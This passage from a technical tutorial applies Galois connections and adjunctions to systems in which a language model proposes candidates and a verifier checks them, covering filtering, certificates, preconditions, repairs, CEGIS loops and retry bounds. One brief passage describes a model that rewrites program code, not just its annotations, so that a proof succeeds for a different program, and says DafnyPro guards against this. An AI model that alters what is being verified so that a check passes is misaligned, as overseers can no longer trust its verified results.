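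The choice of counterexample affected the number of rounds. One rule picks the counterexample after which the surviving candidates share the most additional obligations. With the method of choosing candidates held fixed, this rule took the fewest possible rounds on all 4,096 tables, while always picking the first failed obligation did so on 3,114. On tables with four candidates and four obligations, the rule took the fewest rounds on 64,731 of 65,536. So the pairing of candidates with properties can help steer a search, at least on tiny problems where the whole table is known. The tutorial describes the mathematics as classical.

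### Filtering

Many AI systems generate a batch of candidates and keep the ones that pass. Let V be the set of all candidates that the verifier accepts for a fixed specification, with suitable certificates if it needs them. If the proposer returns a set A, filtering keeps A ∩ V. For every set B contained in V,

B ⊆ A exactly when B ⊆ A ∩ V.

If B is contained in A, then each member of B is in both A and V, so B is contained in A ∩ V. The converse holds because A ∩ V is contained in A.

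In this construction, the left adjoint is inclusion, which treats a set of verified candidates simply as a set of candidates, and the right adjoint is filtering. The language model only supplies the set A, so it is neither functor. "Proposing is adjoint to verifying" is therefore loose shorthand for a relation between the space of possible proposals and the space of verified ones.

Suppose that the specification is {f1, f2}, so V = {p3, p4}, and that the model returns A = {p1, p3}. Filtering leaves {p3}. The unit and counit describe the two ways of going back and forth:

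- *Unit*: B ⊆ B ∩ V. If every candidate in a set has already passed, filtering loses none of them. The two sets are in fact equal, because the filter doesn't add anything either.
- *Counit*: A ∩ V ⊆ A. The filter outputs only what the proposer supplied. In the example it removes p1, and it can't supply the missing p4.

A filter can thus make a proposer's output safer, but it can't add good candidates that the proposer missed, so if A contains no acceptable candidate, the result is empty.

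The connection also implies that A ∩ V is the largest set of verified candidates in the proposer's output. Oliveira similarly describes `filter`, a standard function in the programming language Haskell, as returning the longest sublist whose elements all satisfy a condition. He shows how such descriptions yield laws before anyone has written the function. For example, he describes `take n` as returning the longest initial part of a list with at most n elements, and from that description alone he derives that `take m` applied after `take n` equals `take` with the smaller of m and n.

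The same method shows that two filters in a row are equivalent to one filter for both conditions. A list fits inside the output of the second filter exactly when its elements all satisfy the second condition and it fits inside the output of the first or, equivalently, when its elements satisfy both conditions and it fits inside the original list. The order of the filters therefore does not affect the result, so a system can run a fast check first and run a slow proof check only on the elements that pass.

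In *Predicate Transformers, (co)Monads and Resolutions*, Hyvernat (2009) generalizes this construction. He calls an operation an interior operator if it preserves the order, never adds anything, and has no further effect when repeated. Filtering is an interior operator, and the sets it leaves unchanged are exactly the subsets of V. For operations that enlarge sets, he proves the mirror-image adjunction between the operation and the inclusion of its unchanged sets.

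Filtering with V obeys these laws even if the verifier is faulty, because a faulty verifier also has a set of accepted candidates. To connect acceptance with correctness, we need the specification.

### Certificates and the missing proposer

Let X be the set of candidates and W the set of possible certificates. For a fixed specification, let R be the set of pairs (x, w) that the verifier accepts. Write Some(R) for the set of candidates with at least one accepted certificate, that is, {x : some w has (x, w) in R}. For any set C of candidates,

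Some(R) ⊆ C exactly when every pair (x, w) in R has x in C.

To prove this from left to right, take a pair (x, w) in R. Then x is in Some(R), so x is in C. From right to left, take a candidate x in Some(R). Some certificate w has (x, w) in R, so x is in C.

We can see the adjunction by writing the right-hand side as R ⊆ C × W, where C × W is the set of all pairs of a candidate in C and any certificate. The left adjoint drops the certificate from each pair, and the right adjoint pairs every candidate in C with every possible certificate.

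Now let C be the set of candidates that meet the specification. The left side then means that every candidate with a valid certificate is correct, whichever proposer found it. The right side means that each accepted pair contains a correct candidate, which is the definition of soundness. This equivalence makes certificates useful, because a designer who proves soundness by checking what an arbitrary accepted pair contains has also covered every possible way of finding such pairs.

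In the factoring example, the verifier accepts a pair (a, b) as a certificate for a number x if a and b are greater than 1 and a × b = x. Whenever the verifier accepts, x is composite, so every number that has an accepted certificate is composite.

The proposer appears nowhere in the statement or the proof, so nobody needs to trust it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* likewise argues that in AI systems that write code and proofs, the language model's probabilities need no justification, because the verifier checks each candidate without relying on them.

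*FCP* (2026), which presents a protocol for verifying material generated by language models, builds this independence into its theorems. It represents the model as a function from the conversation so far to the next proposal, and its proposition covers every such function. The guarantee holds at each turn if the stated assumptions have held and the model's proposals have met a stated condition. Lean checked the proofs of four such propositions. The proofs cover a transcription of the protocol's monitoring circuits, so the researchers tested the actual circuit descriptions separately and found three defects in the compiler that produces them. Afterward, the circuits and the reference version agreed on all 1,747,852 cycles compared.

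In a practical version, the proposer sends the certificate along with the work. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025), a newsletter, quotes a proposal for "proof-carrying code completions". A company's server runs the language model and returns code with a proof that the code has a chosen safety property. The user's computer, which may be much less powerful, checks the proof independently.

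Completeness means C ⊆ Some(R), so that every correct candidate has at least one accepted certificate. The adjunction doesn't let us restate this as it did soundness, because Some(R) is now on the right of ⊆, where the law for left adjoints doesn't apply. C × W ⊆ R would be too strong, because it would require every certificate, even random text, to work for every correct candidate. Proving completeness requires showing how to construct a suitable certificate for each correct candidate. This difference fits the practice of insisting on soundness and tolerating some incompleteness, although the difficulty of finding proofs is a more basic reason for that practice.

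### Programs, preconditions and postconditions

The fourth construction concerns what happens when a program runs. Treat a program c as a set of pairs (s, t), where c can start in state s and finish in state t. A program that makes random choices may have several end states for one start state, and a program that runs forever from s has no pair that begins with s. For a set P of start states and a set Q of end states, define:

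- the *strongest postcondition* sp(c, P), which is the set of states in which c can finish after starting in P;
- the *weakest liberal precondition* wlp(c, Q), which is the set of start states from which c, if it finishes, always finishes in Q.

The two are adjoint:

sp(c, P) ⊆ Q exactly when P ⊆ wlp(c, Q).

Both sides mean that whenever s is in P and c can take s to t, t is in Q. Lampson (2023) gives this as the meaning of {P} c {Q}, the basic statement of Hoare logic, a standard system for reasoning about programs. To prove such a statement, we can work forwards from P and check whether all the resulting states are in Q, or work backwards from Q and check whether the resulting states include all of P. *Total Outcome Logic* (2024) calls this Galois connection "well known".

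If c is the program x := x + 1 on the integers and P is the set of states where x ≥ 0, then sp(c, P) = {x ≥ 1}.

- If Q is x ≥ 1, the forward check succeeds because sp(c, P) equals Q. For the backward check, x + 1 ≥ 1 means x ≥ 0, so wlp(c, Q) is P itself.
- If Q is x ≥ 2, the forward check fails because c can finish with x = 1. The backward check fails because wlp(c, Q) is {x ≥ 1}, which leaves out the start state x = 0.

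In the second case, the same run, from 0 to 1, makes both checks fail. Cousot (2023), in *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation*, uses the same program but also records the starting value x₀, so the postcondition is x = x₀ + 1. A postcondition of this form can express how the result depends on the input, as a specification for sorting must.

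The word "liberal" refers to the condition "if it finishes". States from which c runs forever therefore belong to wlp(c, Q) for every Q. An example from Cousot is a factorial loop that lowers n by 1 until n is 0, so it never stops if n starts negative.

The unit and counit again describe round trips:

- *Unit*: P ⊆ wlp(c, sp(c, P)). If we work out everywhere c can finish from P, and then ask which start states are sure to finish there, we get back at least P.
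- *Counit*: sp(c, wlp(c, Q)) ⊆ Q. If we start only where the precondition allows, every end state is one we wanted.

For x := x + 1 on the integers, the unit and counit are both equalities, since subtracting 1 undoes the step. The program x := 0 discards the starting value. If P = {5}, the program can finish only at 0, but every integer start state leads to 0, so the unit is the inclusion of {5} in the set of all integers. If Q is the set of integers with x ≥ 0, every start state leads to a result in Q, but the only result is 0, so the counit is the inclusion of {0} in Q.

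Filtering and certificates are special cases. If c takes a pair (x, w) and returns x, then sp(c, R) is Some(R) and wlp(c, C) is C × W. If c takes a verified candidate and returns it unchanged as an ordinary candidate, then sp is inclusion and wlp sends A to A ∩ V. According to *Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement* (2013), every order-preserving Galois connection between the subsets of one set and the subsets of another has this form for some relation. Hyvernat derives the order-reversing connection between candidates and properties from a relation too. The adjunction in each of the four constructions therefore comes directly from a relation of the kind "x meets y" or "x leads to y".

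The connection between sp and wlp exists for every relation c, so it holds for any program. New considers a stricter kind of adjunction, in which the relation itself must have an adjoint, rather than the maps on sets derived from it. He shows that this happens only if the relation is a function, and that its adjoint is the same function read backwards. A program c would therefore have to finish from every start state, with exactly one result for each.

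### Composing checks

Most programs do one thing after another. Write c₁;c₂ for the program that runs c₁ and then c₂. Its weakest liberal precondition is

wlp(c₁;c₂, Q) = wlp(c₁, wlp(c₂, Q)).

So to find what must hold at the beginning, we start with what we want at the end, work back through c₂, and then work back through c₁. The adjunction gives a proof. For any set P of start states, these statements are equivalent:

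1. P ⊆ wlp(c₁;c₂, Q)
2. sp(c₁;c₂, P) ⊆ Q
3. sp(c₂, sp(c₁, P)) ⊆ Q
4. sp(c₁, P) ⊆ wlp(c₂, Q)
5. P ⊆ wlp(c₁, wlp(c₂, Q))

The step from 2 to 3 holds because the end states of c₁;c₂ are those that c₂ can reach from the end states of c₁. Every other step applies the adjunction once. Because P was arbitrary, the two preconditions have the same subsets, so they are equal. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to programs, so any two Galois connections combine in the same way if the second starts at the ordered set where the first ends.

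Suppose c₁ is x := x + 1 and c₂ is x := 2x. We run c₁ and then c₂, and we want x ≥ 6 at the end. Before the doubling, we need 2x ≥ 6, so x ≥ 3. Before the addition, we need x + 1 ≥ 3, so x ≥ 2. Starting at 2 gives 3 and then 6, while starting at 1 gives 2 and then 4. If we double first, we need x ≥ 5 before the addition and 2x ≥ 5 before the doubling, so the smallest integer that works is 3. Unlike two filters, two program steps can't in general be swapped.

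Lampson states the corresponding rule for separate contracts. If {P} c₁ {M} and {M} c₂ {Q} both hold, then so does {P} c₁;c₂ {Q}. The condition M is what the two parts agree on at the point where one hands over to the other. By the adjunction, M works exactly when

sp(c₁, P) ⊆ M ⊆ wlp(c₂, Q).

In the example with the addition first, let P be x ≥ 4. Then c₁ guarantees x ≥ 5, while c₂ needs only x ≥ 3, so M could be x ≥ 3, x ≥ 4 or x ≥ 5. The choice affects later changes. If M is x ≥ 3, someone could replace c₁ with x := x − 1 without rechecking c₂, because the new command still guarantees x ≥ 3 when it starts from x ≥ 4. If M is x ≥ 5, the same replacement would break the contract even though the whole program would still be correct. If no M fits between what c₁ guarantees and what c₂ needs, the combined program can violate Q from some state in P, so no pair of contracts can prove it correct.

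This helps with AI-written code because two models can write c₁ and c₂ separately, and a verifier can check each against its own contract without the other's code. Somebody still has to choose M, and for a loop the corresponding condition is the invariant, which the adjunction doesn't supply.

Since wlp is a right adjoint, it also satisfies

wlp(c, Q₁ ∩ Q₂) = wlp(c, Q₁) ∩ wlp(c, Q₂),

so a verifier can prove two requirements on the result separately. Since sp is a left adjoint, a proof about all inputs can split them into cases, such as negative and non-negative numbers, and treat each case alone. Hyvernat also gives a converse: an operation on sets that preserves all unions comes from some relation in the same way as sp, and one that preserves all intersections comes from some relation in the same way as wlp.

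People calculated with preconditions long before language models existed. Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) is an early source, although its weakest preconditions also require the program to finish. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) uses a Galois connection to show that forward and backward reasoning are equivalent in a more general setting. *A Taxonomy of Predicate Transformer Monads for Specifying Monadic Programs* (2026) extends earlier Galois connections of this kind to programs with mutable state, written in a style common in functional programming.

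Cousot uses Galois connections to design the rules of verification systems. He starts with a full description of what a program can do, including whether it runs forever. A chain of Galois connections then removes whatever a particular logic can't express, and he calculates the logic's proof rules from what remains. Because he derives the rules from the description of the program, they are sound and complete with respect to it by construction. In the older approach, people wrote the rules first and then had to prove them right. For Hoare's 1969 logic, those proofs came years later. Cousot compares 40 logics by combining only eight of these Galois connections, plus one that all the logics share.

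## When does the adjunction fail?

Filtering a proposer's output is right adjoint to inclusion, no matter which candidates the verifier accepts. Every accept-or-reject test therefore gives an adjunction, even if the test accepts wrong programs.

A test can accept or reject each of the four sorting candidates, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tests. Only p4 sorts, so only two of these tests are sound: one accepts p4 alone and the other accepts nothing. The other fourteen accept at least one program that doesn't sort, but filtering with them obeys the same laws. The laws also hold for a test that accepts any program whose file name has an even number of letters. If "propose-verify adjunction" means only that filtering obeys these laws, it gives no reason to trust the verifier.

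Automatic program repair has the same problem in practice. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes all the given tests and "correct" if human analysis finds it right. A filter for plausible patches is a valid right adjoint, but a plausible patch can still fail a new test. *PathFix* (2025) derives constraints that a repaired program must meet on the faulty paths, but treats them as necessary and not sufficient, because a patch that meets them can still break inputs that worked before. It therefore also tests those inputs and turns any failure into a constraint on the next patch.

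### Where the adjunction has content

The certificate construction has more content because it involves the set of correct candidates. Both sides of its law are false for an unsound verifier, so it doesn't prove soundness either, but it reduces soundness to a claim about one arbitrary accepted pair.

With programs, a faulty tool can break the law itself. Suppose a tool takes a program c and a required result Q and returns a set g(Q), which it presents as the weakest liberal precondition. The program fixes the strongest postcondition sp and therefore, as *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* shows, its only right adjoint. If g differs from the true precondition anywhere, then the law

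sp(c, P) ⊆ Q exactly when P ⊆ g(Q)

fails for some P and Q. Take the program x := x + 1 on the integers, with x ≥ 2 required at the end. The right answer is x ≥ 1.

- If the tool returns x ≥ 0, the law fails for P = {0}, because the program finishes at 1. The tool is unsound.
- If the tool returns x ≥ 5, the law fails for P = {1}, because the program finishes at 2 as required. The tool is sound but rejects starting states that are safe.

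Contracts also differ from arbitrary tests in how they compose. Two contracts that share a middle condition combine, whatever the programs are. By contrast, a test that accepts any program of at most ten lines will pass two six-line programs and fail the twelve-line program that runs one after the other. Filtering with this test is still an adjunction, but we can't use passing verdicts on the parts to verify the whole.

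The triviality objection therefore holds for filtering but not for the other uses. An adjunction is informative when at least one of its maps comes from an account of what programs do or what specifications mean, and it can be no more accurate than that account.

### When a proposal has a greatest verified part

Filtering a batch checks each candidate separately. A plan is a single candidate with many steps, and if it fails, a user may want to keep the acceptable part. Whether there is one best part to keep depends on the rule the plan must satisfy.

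We write x ≤ y when proposal x is part of proposal y, and we assume that the proposals form a *complete lattice*, meaning that every collection of proposals has a *join*, the smallest proposal that contains them all, and a *meet*, the largest proposal that they all contain. If plans are sets of steps, joins are unions and meets are intersections. A *greatest verified part* of x is a verified part of x that contains every other verified part of x.

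**Theorem.** Every proposal has a greatest verified part exactly when every join of verified proposals is verified.

*Proof.* Suppose first that joins of verified proposals are verified. Given x, let g be the join of all its verified parts. Then g is verified. It is part of x, because x contains all these parts and g is the smallest proposal that does. Since g contains every verified part of x, it is the greatest verified part.

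Now suppose that every proposal has a greatest verified part. Take any collection of verified proposals, let j be their join, and let g be the greatest verified part of j. Each member of the collection is a verified part of j, so g contains it. Since j is the smallest proposal that contains them all, j ≤ g. We also have g ≤ j, so j = g, and j is verified. ∎

The collection may be empty. Its join is the empty proposal, so the theorem requires the verifier to accept the proposal to do nothing.

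If G(x) is the greatest verified part of x, then for every verified v,

v ≤ x exactly when v ≤ G(x).

G is thus right adjoint to the inclusion of verified proposals in all proposals. The theorem is a special case of a general result about ordered sets. nLab's *adjoint functor theorem* gives the dual result that if an ordered set has all meets and a map out of it preserves them, the map has a left adjoint. *Abstract Compilation as Abstraction of Operator Semantics, applied to Cost Analysis* (2026) gives formulas for both adjoints between complete lattices. For our inclusion, the formula for the right adjoint is the join we used in the proof.

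A plan can include any combination of steps A, B and C, which cost 60, 60 and 30. The table shows the result of applying three rules to each of the eight possible plans.

| Plan | Total cost | No step costs more than 33 | A only together with C | Total at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| A | 60 | no | no | yes |
| B | 60 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
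| A, B | 120 | no | no | no |
| A, C | 90 | no | yes | yes |
| B, C | 90 | no | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | 150 | no | yes | no |

The limit of 33 applies to each step separately. If every step in two plans is within the limit, so is every step in their union, and filtering {A, B, C} step by step leaves {C}.

We can't check the rule that A needs C one step at a time, because A satisfies it in {A, C} but not alone. Combining plans that satisfy the rule still gives a plan that satisfies it, because adding steps never removes C. Every plan therefore has a greatest verified part, which for {A, B} is {B}.

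Two parts of a plan can each be within the total budget while their union exceeds it. {A, C} and {B, C} both cost 90, but their union costs 150. Both are maximal, meaning nothing else from the original plan fits within the budget. A greatest verified part of {A, B, C} would have to contain both, so it would be the whole plan, which is over budget. The budget rule therefore has no filter of this kind, however good the verifier is.

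A planner can choose between the two, for example by picking the more valuable one, but that adds a preference that isn't part of the budget. It can also replace the rule with a stricter one that is preserved under unions. If no step may cost more than 33, then no plan made from these three steps can exceed 100, and a greatest verified part always exists. However, the stricter rule rejects {A, C}, which was within budget.

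Control engineers make the same trade-off. In supervisory control, a supervisor keeps a machine within a permitted set of event sequences by disabling certain events, but it may not see everything the machine does. Suppose a machine can start and can also develop a silent fault, and the supervisor sees only starts. The supervisor can enforce "the machine may start, and there is no fault" if something else rules out the fault. It can also enforce "there may be a fault, and the machine never starts". It can't enforce the union of the two, which permits a start only if no fault has occurred, because it can't detect faults.

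The property that fails here is observability. In *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) explain that the ordinary check on one set of sequences ignores the sequences that only the other set permits. Their stricter check compares sequences that look alike to the supervisor across a fixed background set. If the background is the union in the example, the behaviour with starts fails and the behaviour without them passes. They prove that unions preserve the stricter property, so a greatest part exists. An older, even stricter property called normality also guaranteed this, but it generally kept less of the permitted behaviour.

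### Repair and the least verified change

Instead of removing what fails, a system might add whatever is missing. The best repair of x would be a verified proposal F(x) that contains x and lies inside every other verified proposal that contains x. Then, for every verified v,

F(x) ≤ v exactly when x ≤ v,

and F is left adjoint to inclusion. Reversing the order in the theorem shows that every proposal has such a repair exactly when every meet of verified proposals is verified.

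The rule "A only together with C" satisfies this. If two plans respect it, so does their intersection, and the least repair of {A} is {A, C}. If there is a fourth step, D, and the rule is instead that A needs C or D, then {A, C} and {A, D} are both verified, but their intersection {A} isn't. The plan {A} then has two minimal repairs and no least one. The union of two plans that respect the new rule still respects it, so a plan can have a greatest verified part even when it has no least repair.

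We can order repairs to an existing object by which changes they include. *Fault Localization in Web Applications via Model Finding* (2016) defines a repair as a set of changes that makes an object meet a property, and a *prime* repair as one that contains no smaller repair. An object may have several prime repairs. Suppose two boxes on a web page should line up, but one is 10 pixels from the edge and the other is 20. We can move the first box to 20 or the second to 10. A least repair would have to be contained in both of these repairs, so it would make no changes and leave the boxes misaligned. Making both changes also fails, because the boxes swap positions.

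Code patches behave similarly. If a function must return 4 for the input 2, both x + x and x × x work. *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"* (2014) describes two fixes for one bug that both pass all the tests, and argues that there is no unique way to decide which is more acceptable. A fuller specification might exclude one of them, but it can still allow many correct programs. In *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025), a language model proposes replacements for suspicious lines, Dafny checks each one, and the system lists the patches that pass instead of looking for a single best one.

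### Keeping existence and dropping uniqueness

Some weaker notions keep part of what an adjunction provides. One is the *weak left adjoint*, from Kainen's *Weak Adjoint Functors* (1971). In *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (2026), Kincaid and Zhu use it to study software that infers facts about programs, such as loop invariants.

Let γ be a functor from simple models to programs. A weak left adjoint assigns to each program A a model α(A) and an arrow η from A to γ(α(A)). For every model B and every arrow f from A to γ(B), there must be at least one arrow g from α(A) to B such that f equals η followed by γ(g). In an ordinary adjunction there is exactly one such g and α is a functor, but in a weak one α need not be a functor. A functor can also have several weak adjoints (nLab, *weak adjoint*).

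One of Kincaid and Zhu's examples is a loop that runs while x < 5. Each pass adds 1 to x and then adds the new x to y. They approximate it by a model in which each variable has a fixed limit on how much it can change per pass. With u = −x, v = x and w = y, and with primes for the values after a pass, the model is

u′ ≤ u − 1, v′ ≤ v + 1, w′ ≤ w + 5.

Together, the conditions on u and v make x rise by exactly 1 on each pass. After k passes, x has risen by k and y by at most 5k. If the loop starts with x = 1 and y = 0, it makes four passes and ends with y = 14, within the bound of 20.

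This model is "best" in the sense that any other model of the same type can be derived from it. For example, we can derive the model q′ ≤ q + 2, where q = 2x, by setting q = 2v, since v rises by at most 1. We can also set q = u + 3v, which also equals 2x and rises by at most −1 + 3 = 2. These two derivations are two different arrows, whereas an ordinary adjunction would have only one.

Kincaid and Zhu analyse the model and translate the answer back to the program. Suppose f relates program A to program B. Following f with B's η gives an arrow from A to B's model. This must factor through A's model, which gives an arrow from A's model to B's. Their proof uses only the existence of this arrow, not its uniqueness. With some technical conditions on the translation, they show that the method preserves both soundness and the chosen relationships between programs.

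Weak adjoints don't help with the two incomparable patches. In an ordered set uniqueness is automatic, so a weak left adjoint there is an ordinary left adjoint. What the patches need is permission to have several starting points. nLab's *multi-adjoint* compares the possible relaxations:

| | Each arrow factors in exactly one way | Each arrow factors in at least one way |
|---|---|---|
| One best object | left adjoint | weak left adjoint |
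| A set of objects | left multi-adjoint | solution-set condition |

The misaligned boxes have a left multi-adjoint, because each working repair contains exactly one of the two prime repairs. The plan in which A needs C or D doesn't have one, because {A, C, D} contains both minimal repairs. That plan still meets the solution-set condition, which in a finite ordered set only requires a list of minimal repairs. Returning a list of verified patches is therefore a reasonable design, though the list may lack minimal repairs that the proposer didn't find.

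### Why a language model is not a functor

A functor assigns one object to each object, but a sampling language model can return different programs for the same request. Fixing the random choices solves this problem, but a bigger one remains because a functor must also preserve arrows and their composition.

Let the objects be requests and the arrows be edits to them. A functor would turn each edit of a request into a matching edit of the program, and two edits in a row would have the same effect as the combined edit. If a user renames a variable in the request, only that name should change in the program, but a language model may choose a different algorithm. If the user tightens a requirement, the new program may lose a property that the old one had. Two small edits made in turn may also lead to a different program than the combined edit. Nothing in the way the model produces text prevents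 these failures.

Kincaid and Zhu call an analysis *robust* when it preserves a chosen class of relationships between programs, and they prove that an analysis is robust exactly when it is a functor of a certain kind. Ordinary program analyses can lack this property. In one of their examples, a standard method finds that a loop counter stays between 1 and 5. When the loop also updates a second variable that doesn't affect the counter, the method finds only the upper bound. No analysis that gives non-trivial answers about program behaviour can always treat equivalent programs alike, so designers have to choose which relationships to preserve.

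Other software can enforce some of the structure that a model doesn't preserve. *DafnyPro* (2026) has a language model add invariants and other annotations to a Dafny program. A model asked to rewrite the whole program may also alter the code, for instance by changing a variable's initial value, so that the proof succeeds for a different program. DafnyPro therefore removes the annotations from the result and requires the remaining code to be identical to the original. This check is part of the verifier because it decides what the system accepts.

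None of this breaks the certificate construction's adjunction, because the proposer isn't one of the two adjoint maps, and neither map changes when the model gives a different answer.

Randomness affects how often a candidate passes. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in 20 attempts and about 95% in 60. With a sound verifier, the extra attempts only take more time. But if the verifier is unsound and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong candidate that passes, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

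### Timeouts and unknown verdicts

A sound system must not accept a program when its SMT solver times out or answers "unknown", even if the program is correct. Suppose candidates a, b and c are all correct, and the solver verifies a in 2 seconds and b in 40 seconds but never decides c. With a limit of 10 seconds the accepted set is {a}, and with 60 seconds it is {a, b}. Filtering is an adjunction in both cases, so the adjunction laws can hold even when correct candidates are missing.

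Laws about combining specifications are more fragile. A candidate meets two properties together exactly when it meets each one, but a verifier may accept it for each property separately and not for both together. If each property takes 6 seconds to prove and the limit is 10 seconds, a candidate can pass both checks separately but get "unknown" when the solver has to prove them together. In such cases, a system should run the checks separately and combine the results, because two sound acceptances still imply that both properties hold.

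A time limit can also leave a plan without a greatest verified part, even when the rule applies to each step separately. Suppose steps A, B and C are all acceptable, and the checker needs 4 seconds per step but has only 10 seconds for the whole plan. It accepts any two steps but runs out of time on three. {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are then all maximal, so none is greatest, as with the money budget. Giving each step its own time limit solves the problem.

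A search that prunes candidates when the verifier returns "unknown" can discard the only correct one, because "unknown", unlike a counterexample, proves nothing about the candidate or similar ones.

Verdicts near the time limit may change with the load on the computer. The accepted set is then not fixed, and filtering the same batch twice can give different results. Limiting the number of solver steps instead of seconds makes the verdict repeatable if the solver's other choices are fixed, but small edits can still change it. Kincaid and Zhu cite reports of "butterfly effects", in which a minor change in one part of a program alters the verification outcome in unrelated parts. They also cite Coverity, a commercial bug-finding tool whose developers avoided SMT solving, randomization and time-outs to keep its bug reports stable.

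## Which formal models describe the loop between proposer and verifier?

Most systems that pair a language model with a verifier work in rounds. The model proposes a candidate, and if the verifier rejects it, the model tries again using the error message. The adjunctions described so far relate whole sets of candidates, properties or states, and do not represent rounds. A formal model of the loop has to define what the system keeps from one round to the next, which moves it may make, and what can be concluded when it stops.

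### Learning from counterexamples

Many synthesis problems ask for one candidate that works on every input. Write φ(c, x) for "candidate c is right on input x". The goal is to find a c for which φ(c, x) holds for every x in a set X. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), a method older than language models, keeps a set E of inputs that have refuted earlier candidates. E starts empty, and the method repeats two steps:

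1. The synthesiser finds a c that is right on every input in E. If there is none, the problem has no solution and the method stops.
2. The verifier looks for an x in X on which c is wrong. If there is none, it accepts c. Otherwise it adds x to E.

Suppose we want a whole number c such that x + c > 10 for every whole number x from 0 to 5, and the synthesiser always proposes the smallest c that fits E.

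| Round | E | Proposal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 0 | refuted at x = 5, since 5 + 0 = 5 |
| 2 | {5} | 6 | refuted at x = 0, since 0 + 6 = 6 |
| 3 | {0, 5} | 11 | accepted |

The loop is sound if the verifier is sound. It also makes progress, because each proposal is correct on every input in E, so any input that refutes it must be new. With six inputs there can be at most six refutations, so the loop ends within seven rounds. If the set of candidates is finite, its size also limits the number of rounds, because no candidate can be proposed twice.

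When both sets are infinite, the loop may run forever even though a solution exists. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers and ∞, and a candidate c must be at least as large as every whole number, so only ∞ works. A synthesiser that tries finite numbers first will propose 0, which is refuted at 1, then propose 1, which is refuted at 2, and so on without end.

If we treat each input as a property, the candidates that fit E are Mod(E) in the Galois connection between candidates and properties. In the example, Mod({5}) is c ≥ 6, while Mod({0}) is c ≥ 11, and every candidate with c ≥ 11 fits all six inputs. If the verifier had returned x = 0 first, the loop would have taken one fewer round. The proofs of soundness and progress don't use the connection.

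### What changes when a language model does the guessing

Many tools replace the synthesiser with a language model and send it the counterexamples as text. Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, argues that the resemblance to CEGIS is misleading. Nothing forces the model to follow the feedback. After receiving the counterexample x = 5, it might propose 3, or even 0 again. The loop is still sound because the verifier rejects every wrong candidate, but it may call the model indefinitely, even when there are finitely many candidates.

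A tool can test each proposal against E before calling the verifier. This saves verifier time on repeated mistakes, but the model may keep making them.

Bembenek's alternative is to put the model inside a conventional search. He starts from a *transition system*, which consists of states and permitted steps between them. In a search for programs, for instance, a state could be a partly written program, and a step could fill one gap according to the grammar of the language. A *neurosymbolic transition system* pairs each such state with "intuition", meaning whatever data the neural network uses. In the simplest version, this is text. Two operations act on it:

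- *combine* takes two pieces of intuition and merges them, so that the system can add a note about each step it takes;
- *infer* takes the current intuition and draws an informal conclusion, for example by prompting a language model with the text.

When several steps are possible, the intuition influences the choice, but the new system can take only steps that the original transition system permits. If every run of the original ends within k steps, so does every run of the new system. Soundness also carries over, because the original could have derived anything the new system derives.

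The search must also be *fair* to guarantee that it eventually finds a solution, meaning that bad advice can't postpone any option forever. A simple way to ensure this is to alternate between the model's guesses and a fixed list. In the example above, 11 is twelfth on the list 0, 1, 2 and so on, so an alternating search reaches it by the 24th check even if every guess is useless, and on the first check if the model guesses 11 straight away.

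Bembenek sketches a logic programming language built this way. The programmer writes rules for what counts as a program and what counts as a correct one. The runtime asks the model for a candidate, along with a derivation showing how the rules produce it and establish that it is correct. It then searches for derivations, starting near the suggested one. When the search finds that a step of the model's derivation is impossible, that fact is added to the intuition and the model updates its guess.

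The position paper reports only one experiment, a proof-of-concept test in which ChatGPT produced successful derivations for a type inference problem written as a logic program. The guarantees are also easy to overrate. The number of possible programs, like the number of possible proofs, grows exponentially with length, so without good advice from the model, a search guaranteed to succeed eventually may never do so in practice. The main benefit is that when the model's proposal is nearly right, an orderly search of similar candidates can find a correct one.

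### How many attempts should we expect?

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) model a pipeline with four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and proving the resulting formulas with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. After a success the process moves to the next stage, and after a failure it tries the same stage again. The number of attempts has no guaranteed limit, but according to their theorem, if δ is constant and above zero, the process finishes with probability 1, after 4/δ attempts on average.

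To derive this, let m be the average number of attempts at one stage. We always make the first attempt, and with probability 1 − δ we are then back where we started. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m,

which gives m = 1/δ. The averages for the four stages add up to 4/δ. This is 8 attempts when δ is 0.5 and 40 when δ is 0.1.

A version of the result still holds if we assume only that every attempt has at least a chance δ of success, whatever happened before it. The probability that a stage needs more than n attempts is then at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of attempts, which is at most 1/δ. Attempts don't have to be independent, and stages don't have to be equally hard, but the same δ must apply after any number of failures.

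The theorem concludes that the process always reaches verification, but it makes the strong assumption that the language model always has a nonzero chance of producing a candidate that passes. The chance is zero if the specification contradicts itself, because no candidate can meet it, or if the verifier times out on every correct candidate the model can produce. The theorem's conclusion doesn't cover such tasks, because its assumption excludes them.

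Tasks also differ in difficulty, so putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula will generally underestimate the average number of attempts. Suppose the chance of success per attempt is 0.9 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the other half. The average chance is 0.5, for which the formula gives 8 attempts per task. But the easy tasks take about 4.4 attempts and the hard ones take 40, so the true average is about 22.

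The chance of success may also fall during a task, for example because old errors fill up the model's context. If it is 1/4 on the first attempt at a stage, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the probability that no attempt ever succeeds is 1/2, even though each attempt has a nonzero chance.

The theorem also assumes that after a failure, the system only has to retry the same stage. But when an SMT solver rejects a proof, the fault may be in the code, and the system may have to start over. If every failure sent the system back to the first stage, it would need four successes in a row. That takes 30 attempts on average when δ is 0.5, and 11,110 when δ is 0.1.

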